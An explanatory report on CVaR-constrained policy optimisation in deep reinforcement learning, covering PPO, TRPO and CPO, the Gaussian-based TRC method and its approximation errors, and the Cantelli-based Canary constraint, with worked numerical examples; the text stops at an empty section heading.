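# CVaR-constrained PPO and trust-region methods in deep reinforcement learning

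## What does a limit on the worst episodes ask of a policy?

CVaR-constrained policy optimisation methods train a reinforcement learning agent to collect as much reward as it can while keeping the average cost of its worst episodes under a fixed limit. That average is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure borrowed from finance. Most of the methods modify one of two standard training algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO).

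In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step $t$, it observes a state $s_t$, picks an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. One run from start to finish is an episode. The agent chooses actions using a policy, written $\pi$. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a probability distribution over actions. Because the actions and usually the environment are random, the same policy can produce very different episodes, some harmless and some disastrous.

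### Costs and limits

The obvious way to make such an agent careful is to subtract a penalty from the reward at every unsafe step, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested this approach on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred costs outside a narrower safe zone. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot incurred massive costs, and with a coefficient of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

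The constrained Markov decision process keeps the two quantities apart. Each step yields a cost $c_t$ alongside the reward, for instance 1 whenever a robot stands in a hazard zone and 0 otherwise. The cost return is the total over one episode,

$$C=\sum_t \gamma^t c_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, gives later costs less weight. $C$ is a random quantity, since episodes differ. The standard problem is to maximise the expected reward return $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\right]$ subject to

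$$\mathbb{E}[C]\le d .$$

This is the expected-cost constraint. The designer sets $d$, the highest expected cost that is tolerable, and the algorithm determines how much weight to give cost relative to reward.

A policy whose episodes cost 0 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1 has a mean cost return of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. It meets an expected-cost limit of 25 by the same margin as a policy that costs exactly 10 in every episode. *TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2022) illustrates this problem with two policies whose cost returns are Gaussian with the same mean but different variances. If the system breaks down above some high level of cost, it breaks down more often under the policy with the larger variance, but a limit on the mean does not distinguish between the two.

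### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) is the cost return that a policy exceeds in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of its episodes:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)=\inf\{x:\ \mathbb{P}(C>x)\le\alpha\}.$$

Keeping the VaR at or below $d$ is equivalent to keeping the violation probability $\mathbb{P}(C>d)$ at or below $\alpha$. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses this equivalence to state its safety goal. For the accident-prone policy and $\alpha=0.1$, the VaR is 0 because the cost exceeds 0 in exactly one tenth of episodes. The policy therefore passes a VaR limit of 25, and it would still pass if the accident cost 10,000, because the VaR marks where the tail begins and doesn't depend on how large the costs beyond that point are.

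CVaR averages over that tail:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(C)\,du .$$

The CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the mean cost return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. In the example, the worst tenth of episodes are all accidents, so the CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is 100. The policy therefore violates a CVaR limit of 25, even though it satisfies an expected-cost limit of 25.

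To meet the limit if an accident still costs 100, the policy has to reduce the probability of an accident from 0.1 to 0.025. The worst tenth of episodes would then contain one accident for every three clean episodes, for an average cost of 25. Alternatively, accidents could stay as frequent but cost 25 each. A CVaR limit therefore restricts frequency and severity together, and how they combine depends on $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.2$ the original policy has a CVaR of 50, since only half of the worst fifth are accidents, and at $\alpha=1$ the CVaR is the mean.

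CVaR is never smaller than VaR at the same $\alpha$. Rockafellar and Uryasev observe in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* that investment portfolios with a low CVaR must therefore also have a low VaR. Likewise, a policy that truly meets a CVaR limit of $d$ at $\alpha=0.1$ exceeds $d$ in at most a tenth of its episodes. But a policy can exceed $d$ that rarely and still violate the CVaR limit, as the accident example shows.

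Many papers, including *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), use a shorter definition of CVaR, the mean cost given that the cost is at least the VaR. For continuous distributions this agrees with the integral. In the running example, however, the VaR is 0 and every episode costs at least 0, so the "tail" is the whole distribution and the definition gives 10 instead of 100. (Ying and colleagues optimise a different formula in training, which does not have this defect.) The same problem can arise in practice, because costs that count collisions or hazardous steps are often exactly zero. Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, include the necessary condition that the cost has zero probability of being exactly equal to the VaR, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*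 works out the properties of CVaR for losses that may be discrete.

Papers define $\alpha$ in different ways. Kim and Oh use it for the share of episodes in the tail, so 0.1 means the worst 10%. Ying and colleagues, and Chow and Ghavamzadeh, use it for a confidence level, so the same tail has $\alpha=0.9$. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) treats $\alpha$ as a confidence level in its formula but describes CVaR in its prose as the average of the worst $\alpha$-fraction of losses. Anyone who followed the prose at $\alpha=0.9$ would average the worst 90% of episodes and get about 11 for the accident-prone policy. Tangri and Calliess use $\varepsilon$ for the tail share. From here on, $\alpha$ is always the tail fraction, and this report converts confidence levels from the literature to match. Signs also differ, because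 some papers, including Ying and colleagues', apply CVaR to reward, where the bad tail is the low one.

### How PPO and trust-region methods change a policy

The algorithms that follow are all on-policy. They gather a batch of episodes with the current policy, use it to improve the policy, throw the batch away and gather another. The central quantity is the advantage

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s),$$

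where $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the policy's usual behaviour and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$. A policy-gradient step makes actions with positive advantage more likely and actions with negative advantage less likely. Put costs in place of rewards and the same definition gives the cost advantage $A_C^\pi$.

Nobody knows the true advantage, so a second network, the critic, learns to predict $V$. Generalised advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) analysed in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combines the critic's predictions with the observed rewards. It starts from the one-step error $\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$, which measures how much better a step went than the critic predicted, and adds up later errors with shrinking weights:

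$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\kappa)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

At $\kappa=0$ the estimate relies fully on the critic and has little noise, but an inaccurate critic biases it. At $\kappa=1$ it uses the rewards that actually followed, so it no longer depends on the critic's accuracy but has much more noise. This parameter is called $\lambda$ in the literature, but here $\lambda$ is reserved for the Lagrange multiplier in constrained problems, which is unrelated.

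An advantage gives a direction and leaves open how far to go. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, begin with an exact identity: the return of a new policy $\pi'$ equals the return of the old policy $\pi$ plus the old policy's discounted advantages, summed along the new policy's episodes. Those episodes do not exist yet. TRPO therefore averages over the states that the old policy visited, which gives the surrogate

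$$L(\pi')=J(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi,\ a\sim\pi'}\left[A^\pi(s,a)\right].$$

The surrogate matches the true objective in value and slope at $\pi'=\pi$, but becomes less accurate as the policies move apart. TRPO therefore maximises it only within a trust region, the set of policies whose average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the old policy is at most $\delta$. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. In theory, the method should instead penalise the largest divergence in any state. Schulman and colleagues found that this penalty would make the steps very small and that limiting the divergence in every state separately is impractical, so they limited the average.

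PPO gets a similar effect with less machinery. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, take the ratio $\rho_t$ between the new and the old probability of each recorded action and maximise the batch average of

$$\min\left(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right),$$

typically with $\epsilon=0.2$. Suppose an action with positive advantage had probability 0.5. Raising that to 0.6 improves the objective, and going beyond 0.6 adds nothing. The minimum makes the clipping one-sided, in that changes which worsen the objective still count in full. With the incentive for large moves gone, PPO can make several passes over one batch. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82 in the 2017 experiments, against −0.39 without any clipping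 or penalty. The clip discourages large changes without strictly ruling them out.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), from Achiam and colleagues, adds a limit on cost to the trust-region step. It builds a second surrogate out of cost advantages, $L_C(\pi')$, and at each update solves

$$\max_{\pi'}\ L(\pi')\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_C(\pi')\le d,\qquad \overline{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\le\delta .$$

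In practice, CPO replaces both surrogates with linear approximations and the KL term with a quadratic one, computes a step, and then shortens it until the sample estimates satisfy the constraints. If an earlier bad step has left the policy so far over the limit that the approximate problem has no feasible solution inside the trust region, CPO takes a recovery step that ignores reward and only reduces cost. Achiam and colleagues also prove that the expected cost after a regular update exceeds $d$ by at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. The bound assumes exact advantages and is loose, since the factor multiplying $\epsilon_C$ is about 1,400 at $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$.

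PPO has no built-in way to handle a constraint, so the usual approach is the Lagrangian method, which adds the limit to the objective as a penalty: $J(\pi)-\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C]-d)$. After each batch, the algorithm changes the multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ by a small step proportional to $\mathbb{E}[C]-d$, raising it if the policy is over the limit and lowering it if the policy is under. With a limit of 25, the accident-prone policy's expected cost is 15 below the limit, so $\lambda$ falls under an expected-cost constraint, but its CVaR is 75 above the limit, so $\lambda$ rises under a CVaR constraint. Policies may break the limit before training converges, and a multiplier that reacts too slowly or to noisy estimates makes this worse.

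### Why CVaR does not slot in

Every tool above relies on the quantity of interest being an expected sum of per-step terms. The mean cost return has this form, since $\mathbb{E}[C]=\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[c_t]$, so an ordinary critic can learn it step by step, but CVaR does not. Consider two-step episodes without discounting, where each step costs 50 with probability 0.1. If the two costs always occur together, the episode costs 100 with probability 0.1, as in the running example, and the CVaR is 100. If they never occur together, the episode costs 50 with probability 0.2 and the CVaR is 50. Each step has the same cost distribution in both cases, but CVaR also depends on how costs cluster within an episode, which no function of the current state and action alone can capture.

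This complicates the update rules. The identity behind TRPO and CPO holds for expected discounted sums, so it supplies no surrogate for the CVaR of a nearby policy, and Kim and Oh say it is challenging to find a differentiable estimate of that CVaR throughout the trust region. The variance also needs extra work. When Tangri and Calliess expand the square of the cost return, each step contributes a product of its own cost and the cost accumulated before it, so they have to add that running total to the state. The best policy may need the running total too. Chow and Ghavamzadeh cite earlier results that an optimal policy for CVaR depends on the time step and the accumulated cost as well as the current state. An agent near the end of a high-cost episode may have reason to act differently from one in the same position that has incurred no cost.

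Estimating CVaR directly also leaves little data to work with, because it sorts the batch by cost and averages only the worst fraction $\alpha$. In a batch of 20 episodes at $\alpha=0.1$, that is two episodes. For the accident-prone policy, about 12% of such batches contain no accident and give an estimate of 0, so a policy at four times the limit appears to comply. Another 27% contain one accident and give 50. The remaining 61% give the correct 100, and the estimates average about 74. The plain mean of the same 20 episodes is also noisy, but it is right on average. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) warns that the sample average becomes very unstable for small tails, especially when the cost distribution is heavy-tailed.

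The same shortage affects the gradient. In methods that optimise the CVaR of reward directly, the standard policy gradient discards every episode outside the tail, so at $\alpha=0.1$ nine tenths of the simulation is wasted. *Return Capping* (2025) adds that the policy then cannot learn from its best episodes, and proposes keeping all episodes but truncating the high returns. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) points out that the gradient can also vanish, which analyses assuming continuous rewards tend to overlook. The gradient formula weights each tail episode by its distance from the estimated VaR. In terms of costs, if a batch of 20 episodes contains three or more accidents, the estimated VaR equals the accident cost of 100, so every accident has weight zero. Batches with no accidents also provide no gradient from the tail, so roughly 44% of batches provide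 none in total, even though the policy is badly in breach of its limit.

Researchers met these difficulties as soon as they tried to combine policy gradients with a CVaR limit. In 2014, Chow and Ghavamzadeh set out to minimise a mean loss subject to a limit on the CVaR of the same loss. They rewrote CVaR with an auxiliary threshold, following Rockafellar and Uryasev. After each batch they updated the threshold, the policy and the Lagrange multiplier, with the threshold changing on the fastest schedule and the multiplier on the slowest. Only episodes whose loss reached the threshold entered the tail part of the policy update. Because updates from whole episodes can have high variance, particularly when episodes are long, they also offered alternatives that learn at every step by adding a running cost budget to the state. Chow and colleagues later constrained a cost separate from the quantity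 that the agent minimises, as in the constrained decision process above. They also treated a direct limit on the violation probability, and tested their algorithms on an optimal stopping problem and on choosing online advertisements. Their formulation assumed finitely many states and actions.

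## How does a trust-region method enforce CVaR by assuming Gaussian costs?

TRC, which Kim and Oh published in 2022, adds a CVaR constraint to the trust-region update of a neural network policy. Because TRPO and CPO provide no surrogate for the tail of the cost distribution, Kim and Oh assume that the cost return is Gaussian, so its mean and standard deviation fully determine the tail. They then estimate both for every candidate policy inside the trust region.

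### The closed form

If $C$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\mu+k(\alpha)\,\sigma,\qquad k(\alpha)=\frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha},$$

where $\phi$ is the density of the standard Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution function. The coefficient $k(\alpha)$ is the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of draws from a standard Gaussian. It equals 0.80 at $\alpha=0.5$, 1.65 at $\alpha=0.125$ (the setting in Kim and Oh's experiments), 1.75 at 0.1 and 2.42 at 0.02. At $\alpha=1$ it is zero, and the constraint becomes the ordinary limit on expected cost. The coefficient grows slowly, because a Gaussian tail is thin: moving from the worst tenth of episodes to the worst fiftieth adds only 0.67 standard deviations.

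Assuming Gaussian costs lets the method calculate CVaR from a mean and a variance, which are estimated from every episode in a batch, whereas a direct estimate of CVaR uses only the worst few. Kim and Oh justify the assumption by saying that estimating CVaR from samples takes a lot of computation. They also compared TRC with two methods that estimate CVaR from samples, and suspected that noise in those estimates made training unstable.

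### Learning the second moment

An ordinary cost critic $V_C$ already predicts the mean. For the variance, TRC uses $\sigma^2=\mathbb{E}[C^2]-\mathbb{E}[C]^2$ and trains a further network to predict the first term. This is the cost-square value function,

$$S(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[C^2\mid s_0=s\right].$$

It can learn step by step, as a normal critic does, because the square of a sum splits into manageable parts. Write the cost return from step $t$ as $c_t+\gamma C'$, where $C'$ is the cost return from the next step onwards. Its square is $c_t^2+2\gamma c_t C'+\gamma^2 C'^2$. Given the next state, the expected value of $C'$ is $V_C(s_{t+1})$ and the expected value of $C'^2$ is $S(s_{t+1})$, so

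$$S(s_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[c_t^2+2\gamma\, c_t V_C(s_{t+1})+\gamma^2 S(s_{t+1})\right].$$

For instance, if the current step has a cost of 10 and the rest of the episode is certain to have a total cost of 20, then without discounting the three terms are 100, 400 and 400, which add up to 900, or $30^2$.

The matching advantage, $A_S(s,a)=S(s,a)-S(s)$, measures how much an action raises or lowers the expected squared cost from that state onwards. Kim and Oh estimate it with their own version of generalised advantage estimation:

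$$\delta^S_t=c_t^2+2\gamma\, c_t V_C(s_{t+1})+\gamma^2 S(s_{t+1})-S(s_t),\qquad \hat A^S_t=\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma^2\kappa)^l\,\delta^S_{t+l}.$$

The weights contain $\gamma^2$ because squaring a discounted cost squares the discount too. The cost critic appears in every term, so the estimate depends on the critic's accuracy even when $\kappa=1$, unlike an ordinary advantage estimate. Kim and Oh used $\kappa=0.97$. On one navigation task, $\kappa=0$ gave the lowest score, while $\kappa=1$ scored about as well as $\kappa=0.97$ but led the robot into hazards more often.

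### From a bound to an update

TRC needs the two moments for policies that have not yet run. For the mean it takes CPO's surrogate $L_C(\pi')$. For the second moment it builds a similar one,

$$L_S(\pi')=\mathbb{E}_\pi[C^2]+\frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_2,\ a\sim\pi'}\left[A_S(s,a)\right],$$

where $d_2$ is the distribution of states that the old policy visits, with a state at step $t$ weighted by $\gamma^{2t}$. Putting both into the closed form gives an estimate of the new policy's CVaR. Kim and Oh prove that the estimate is off by at most a multiple of how far the policy has moved:

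$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_{\pi'})\le L_C(\pi')+k(\alpha)\sqrt{L_S(\pi')-L_C(\pi')^2}+K\,D(\pi,\pi').$$

Here $D$ is the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the two policies' action distributions. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The factor $K$ contains powers of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $1/\sigma(\pi')$, so the bound is weakest for a new policy whose cost hardly varies. The left-hand side is the Gaussian formula evaluated at the new policy's true mean and variance, so it equals the new policy's CVaR only if costs are Gaussian.

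Kim and Oh do not impose this bound during training, because the divergence term would force very small steps, as in TRPO. They drop it and limit the average KL divergence, which leaves

$$\max_{\pi'}\ L(\pi')\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_C(\pi')+k(\alpha)\sqrt{L_S(\pi')-L_C(\pi')^2}\le d,\qquad \overline D_{\mathrm{KL}}\le\delta.$$

This problem is non-convex, so TRC replaces the CVaR constraint with a linear approximation around the current policy and then proceeds as CPO does. If no policy in the trust region satisfies the linearised constraint, TRC uses CPO's recovery step, here to lower the estimated CVaR. In each iteration, TRC collects episodes, computes advantages for reward, cost and squared cost, updates the policy once and refits the three critics. Kim and Oh set the limit at 0.025 per time step. Dividing this by $1-\gamma$ gives the limit on the discounted cost return, which is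 2.5 if $\gamma=0.99$.

The update therefore enforces the stated limit only approximately, because it assumes Gaussian costs, drops the divergence term, linearizes the constraint and uses learned moments. The Gaussian assumption would still be an approximation even if the other three were exact.

### The Gaussian shape

The accident-prone policy from the previous section has an exact mean of 10 and standard deviation of 30. With these inputs, the closed form gives the following values.

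| Tail fraction α | k(α) | Gaussian formula | True CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 33.9 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 52.0 | 50 |
| 0.125 | 1.65 | 59.4 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 62.6 | 100 |
| 0.02 | 2.42 | 82.6 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 111.0 | 100 |

The formula understates the CVaR by more than a third at $\alpha=0.1$ and overstates it by 70% at $\alpha=0.5$. It also overstates the CVaR at $\alpha=0.001$, because a Gaussian has no maximum and this policy's cost never exceeds 100. A designer therefore can't correct for the error by always tightening the limit or always loosening it.

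For enforcement, the Gaussian formula's error matters most at the limit itself. Suppose the limit is 25 at $\alpha=0.1$, and training makes accidents less frequent but leaves the cost of each at 100. A true CVaR limit would allow an accident in 2.5% of episodes. The formula gives 29.9 for that policy, so the constraint isn't met until accidents fall to about 1.8%, where the true CVaR is only 18. Now suppose accidents still occur in 10% of episodes but each one costs less. The formula is satisfied once an accident costs 39.9, and since the worst tenth of episodes are all accidents, the true CVaR is also 39.9. The same limit is therefore too strict if training reduces the frequency of accidents and about 60% too lax if it reduces their cost, and nobody knows in advance which will happen.

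The Gaussian assumption can be reasonable for some tasks, because a sum of many small, loosely related costs tends towards a Gaussian shape. Costs from accidents don't follow this pattern. In Kim and Oh's simulation of a wheeled robot, for example, touching an obstacle ends the episode and adds a cost equal to the number of steps remaining.

Their reported results cannot show the error, because they computed the CVaR of trained policies with the same formula, from the mean and variance of the number of hazard entries. On the simplest navigation task, TRC's hazard entries per step had a mean of 0.003 and a reported CVaR of 0.017, below the limit of 0.025. With $k=1.65$, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.0085, nearly three times the mean. A Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation would put roughly 36% of episodes below zero entries, which is impossible. The ratio of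 mean to standard deviation is close to that of the accident-prone policy, so that example is not especially unfair.

In 2026 Tangri and Calliess measured how much a Gaussian tail can underestimate cost violations by trained policies. They used two simulated robot tasks, each with a target of at most 2% of episodes over the cost limit. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs on a limited battery and uses energy with every action. In PointGoal, a robot moves towards targets and tries to avoid hazards. Once training had settled, the limit was 6.1 standard deviations above the mean cost in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal. If costs were Gaussian, they would exceed these limits with probabilities of the order of $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$. The actual violation rates were about 2 million and 30,000 times higher. The EcoAnt result is more surprising because its cost builds up a little at every step, and the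 Gaussian assumption looks most natural for costs of that kind.

These factors compare violation probabilities very far out in the tail, and Tangri and Calliess did not test TRC. The discrepancy in CVaR is much smaller, though still substantial. In PointGoal, roughly 1% of episodes had costs at least five standard deviations above the mean, so the CVaR at $\alpha=0.01$ must be at least about five standard deviations above the mean, while the Gaussian formula would place it at 2.67. A factor of 30,000 in probability therefore corresponds to a factor of at least about 1.9 in the distance between the CVaR and the mean.

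### The other three approximations

Dropping the divergence term is a bigger problem in TRC than in CPO. CPO's surrogate for the mean has the correct slope at the current policy, and its error shrinks with the square of the policy change, so a small enough step is safe. TRC's surrogate for the second moment lacks this property. In their proof, Kim and Oh replace the new policy's cost critic with the old policy's and absorb the difference into the divergence term. That difference shrinks only in proportion to the policy change, so dropping the term removes part of the slope.

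The missing part is the interaction between costs already incurred and costs still to come. Suppose, for example, that the first step of an undiscounted two-step episode always costs 50, and that at the second step the policy has a 0.1 probability of choosing a risky action that costs another 50. The total cost has mean 55 and standard deviation 15, so the constrained quantity at $\alpha=0.1$ is 81.3.

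If a new policy chooses the risky action with probability 0.11, the second moment rises by 75. The square of the second cost contributes 25 of this and its product with the first cost contributes 50, but $L_S$ includes only the 25. The estimated standard deviation falls to 14.0, while the true one rises to 15.6. The estimated constrained quantity falls to 80.0 while the true value rises to 83.0, so the riskier policy would look safer in an update that follows the printed formulas.

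Kim and Oh's experiments do not isolate this error, so its size in practice is unknown. Tangri and Calliess remove it by adding a running total of past cost to the state. In this example, their surrogate gives the full 75.

The linear approximation is usually a smaller problem, because the trust region keeps steps short. It is least accurate when the variance is close to zero, where the square root curves most sharply. If an accident costs 100 and its probability rises from 1% to 2%, the standard deviation rises from 9.9 to 14.0, while the linear approximation predicts 14.9. This overestimate is cautious, but the constraint also curves with the neural network's parameters, which can cause errors in either direction. Shortening a step until the estimates satisfy the constraint, as CPO does, would catch some of these errors, but not errors in the surrogates themselves.

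Learning the moments introduces another problem, because the variance is the difference between two estimates, the second moment and the squared mean. A policy with a mean cost of 20 and a standard deviation of 3 has a second moment of 409. If the network predicts a second moment 2% too low, the estimated variance falls from 9 to 0.8 and the standard deviation from 3 to 0.9. The same relative error hardly matters for the accident-prone policy, whose second moment of 1,000 is far above its squared mean of 100. Training does not force the predicted second moment to stay above the squared mean, so the estimated variance can become negative.

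The loss function also biases the cost-square network's predictions downward. The loss is $(\sqrt{S}-\sqrt{S_{\text{target}}})^2$, averaged over the batch. Taking square roots keeps a few very large squared costs from dominating the training, but the loss is smallest when $S$ is the square of the targets' average square root, which is below the average target whenever the targets vary. If the targets are 0 in nine tenths of episodes and 10,000 in the rest, their average is 1,000, but the loss is smallest at a prediction of 100. This equals the square of the mean cost, so a variance computed from this prediction would be zero.

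Kim and Oh also derive the second moment as an average of $c_t^2+2\gamma c_tV_C(s_{t+1})$ over visited states, so the current policy's variance can be estimated without the cost-square network. The advantages $\hat A^S_t$ still depend on that network.

### Reading the formula as a penalty

The simplest reply to the objection about Gaussian tails is to stop calling the constrained quantity a CVaR. Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, do this for SDAC, a successor to TRC. They define the constraint directly as

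$$\mathbb{E}[C]+k(\alpha)\,\mathrm{Std}[C]\le d$$

and call it a "mean-std" constraint. The definition assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, and $\alpha$ only sets how heavily the standard deviation counts. On this reading the figure of 62.6 for the accident-prone policy is correct, because it is the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations. TRC's bound on nearby policies also survives, since Kim and Oh needed the Gaussian assumption only to identify the formula with CVaR.

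The extra term can serve as a useful safety margin. On a task where a simulated car must press the right button among moving obstacles, SDAC exceeded its limit at $\alpha=1$, where only the mean counts, and met it at $\alpha=0.25$. But meeting the limit no longer guarantees anything definite about the worst tenth of episodes. A designer who chooses $d=25$ because the system can tolerate an average cost of 25 in its worst episodes has to check separately whether the trained policy stays within that average.

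Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that the mean-std quantity is not a coherent risk measure, meaning that it breaks at least one of a standard set of consistency rules. They warn that using it may reduce uncertainty rather than risk. One rule it breaks is that a policy whose cost is never higher than another's must not count as riskier. For example, a policy with a cost of exactly 25 in every episode has a standard deviation of zero and meets a limit of 25. If the cost drops to zero in a tenth of the episodes, the mean falls to 22.5, but the standard deviation rises to 7.5. At $\alpha=0.1$ the formula then gives 35.7, so the improved policy fails, even though no episode's cost exceeds 25 and the true CVaR is 25 in both cases.

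Kim and colleagues name the auxiliary-threshold form of CVaR as a possible remedy, but they did not use it because the extra variable can destabilise training, as they say the earlier TRC experiments showed. They chose the mean-std constraint instead, giving up a precise meaning to get a smoother optimisation problem.

### Where else the formula appears

Kim and Oh took the formula used in TRC from earlier work, including worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), a 2021 method that reuses old data and enforces its limit with a Lagrange multiplier. Tangri and Calliess also describe WCSAC as relying on a Gaussian cost distribution, and their finding about Gaussian tails was aimed at that practice.

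Kim and Oh (2022) extend TRC to reuse data in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*. They keep the closed form but change the surrogates. They measure the two moments of the current policy on fresh episodes, then use a replay buffer of steps that earlier policies took to estimate how a new policy would change those moments. They weight each stored action by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that took it.

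Old data become misleading as the current policy diverges from the policies that collected them, so the method shrinks the trust region as this divergence grows. If the average KL divergence between the buffer's behaviour and the current policy equals the trust-region size $\delta$, the next update can use only 38% of $\delta$. If the divergence is very large, the policy can barely change. The extra data do not correct the assumed Gaussian shape of the cost distribution's tail.

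*Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023) uses the Gaussian formula more loosely. Its method, SIM, sorts episodes into good and bad ones and trains the policy to imitate the good. For CVaR constraints, an episode counts as good if its reward is high enough and its cost plus $k(\alpha)$ standard deviations is within the limit, with $\alpha=0.5$. The standard deviation is computed over all the collected episodes, so the rule effectively lowers the cost limit for every episode by 0.80 standard deviations. Hoang and colleagues also compare SIM with a baseline called PPO-CVaR, but they describe it only as a CVaR-constrained version of PPO and do not write out its constraint, so it is unclear whether it uses the Gaussian formula.

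## What changes when only the mean and variance are trusted?

TRC measures a mean and a variance and assumes the distribution is Gaussian. Canary, an algorithm that Tangri and Calliess proposed in 2026, uses the same two moments but replaces the Gaussian assumption with Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite variance. If the moments are right, Canary's constraint can't underestimate the tail risk, but it often overestimates it by a lot.

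### Cantelli's inequality

For a cost return with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and any $x>0$, the inequality states that

$$\mathbb{P}(C-\mu\ge x)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+x^2}.$$

To prove the inequality, we take any $u\ge 0$. Whenever $C-\mu$ is at least $x$, the square $(C-\mu+u)^2$ is at least $(x+u)^2$. The probability of this event is therefore at most the mean of the first square divided by the second square, which is $(\sigma^2+u^2)/(x+u)^2$. Choosing $u=\sigma^2/x$ minimizes this ratio and gives the inequality.

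Safe reinforcement learning had used the result before. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies it to an agent's uncertainty about how risky an action is, to get a risk level that holds with a chosen confidence. Canary applies it to the cost of whole episodes. With $x=d-\mu$, it says that the violation probability is at most $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+(d-\mu)^2)$. Requiring this to be at most $\alpha$ and rearranging gives Canary's constraint:

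$$\left(\frac1\alpha-1\right)\sigma^2\le(d-\mu)^2,\qquad \mu\le d.$$

The condition on the mean has to be there because squaring hides the sign of $d-\mu$. A policy that costs exactly 100 in every episode has zero variance, so it would pass the first inequality at a limit of 25. Once the mean is below the limit, taking square roots gives

$$\mu+\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\;\sigma\le d,$$

which is TRC's constraint with a different coefficient in place of $k(\alpha)$. At $\alpha=0.1$ the coefficient is 3 instead of 1.75. At $\alpha=0.02$ it is 7 instead of 2.42.

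### The worst CVaR with those moments

This constraint comes from a bound on the violation probability, but its left-hand side is also the largest CVaR that any distribution with that mean and variance can have. If the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes average $\Delta$ above the overall mean, the rest must average $\alpha\Delta/(1-\alpha)$ below it. The gap between the two groups alone contributes $\alpha\Delta^2/(1-\alpha)$ to the variance, so $\Delta$ can be at most $\sigma\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$. It reaches that value only if all episodes within each group have the same cost.

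*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of optimisation when only part of a distribution is known, traces the formula for the worst-case VaR to work from the early 2000s. It credits Zymler and colleagues with discovering in 2013 that the worst-case CVaR has the same value.

For the accident-prone policy, with its mean of 10 and standard deviation of 30, the bound compares with the true CVaR as follows.

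| Tail fraction α | Coefficient | Cantelli bound | True CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 70 | 50 |
| 0.125 | 2.65 | 89.4 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.02 | 7 | 220 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 31.6 | 958 | 100 |

At $\alpha=0.1$ the bound is exact because this policy has the worst-case cost distribution, with a cost of 100 in a tenth of its episodes and 0 in the rest.

At $\alpha=0.02$ the bound is 220, although no episode of this policy has a cost above 100. A different policy, with a cost of 220 in 2% of episodes and about 5.7 in the rest, has the same mean of 10 and standard deviation of 30, and its CVaR is 220. A method that uses only the mean and variance can't distinguish these policies, so the CVaR bound it guarantees can't be lower than 220 for either.

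The bound of 40 at $\alpha=0.5$ is harder to defend. The CVaR could reach it only if half of the episodes had a cost of −20, and costs in these problems are never negative. Because costs are nonnegative, the CVaR can be at most $\mu/\alpha$, which is 20 here and equals the true value. Canary's constraint does not use this limit. For this policy, the limit would tighten the bound only at tail fractions above 0.1, and designers who worry about rare accidents usually want smaller fractions.

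### Three nested limits

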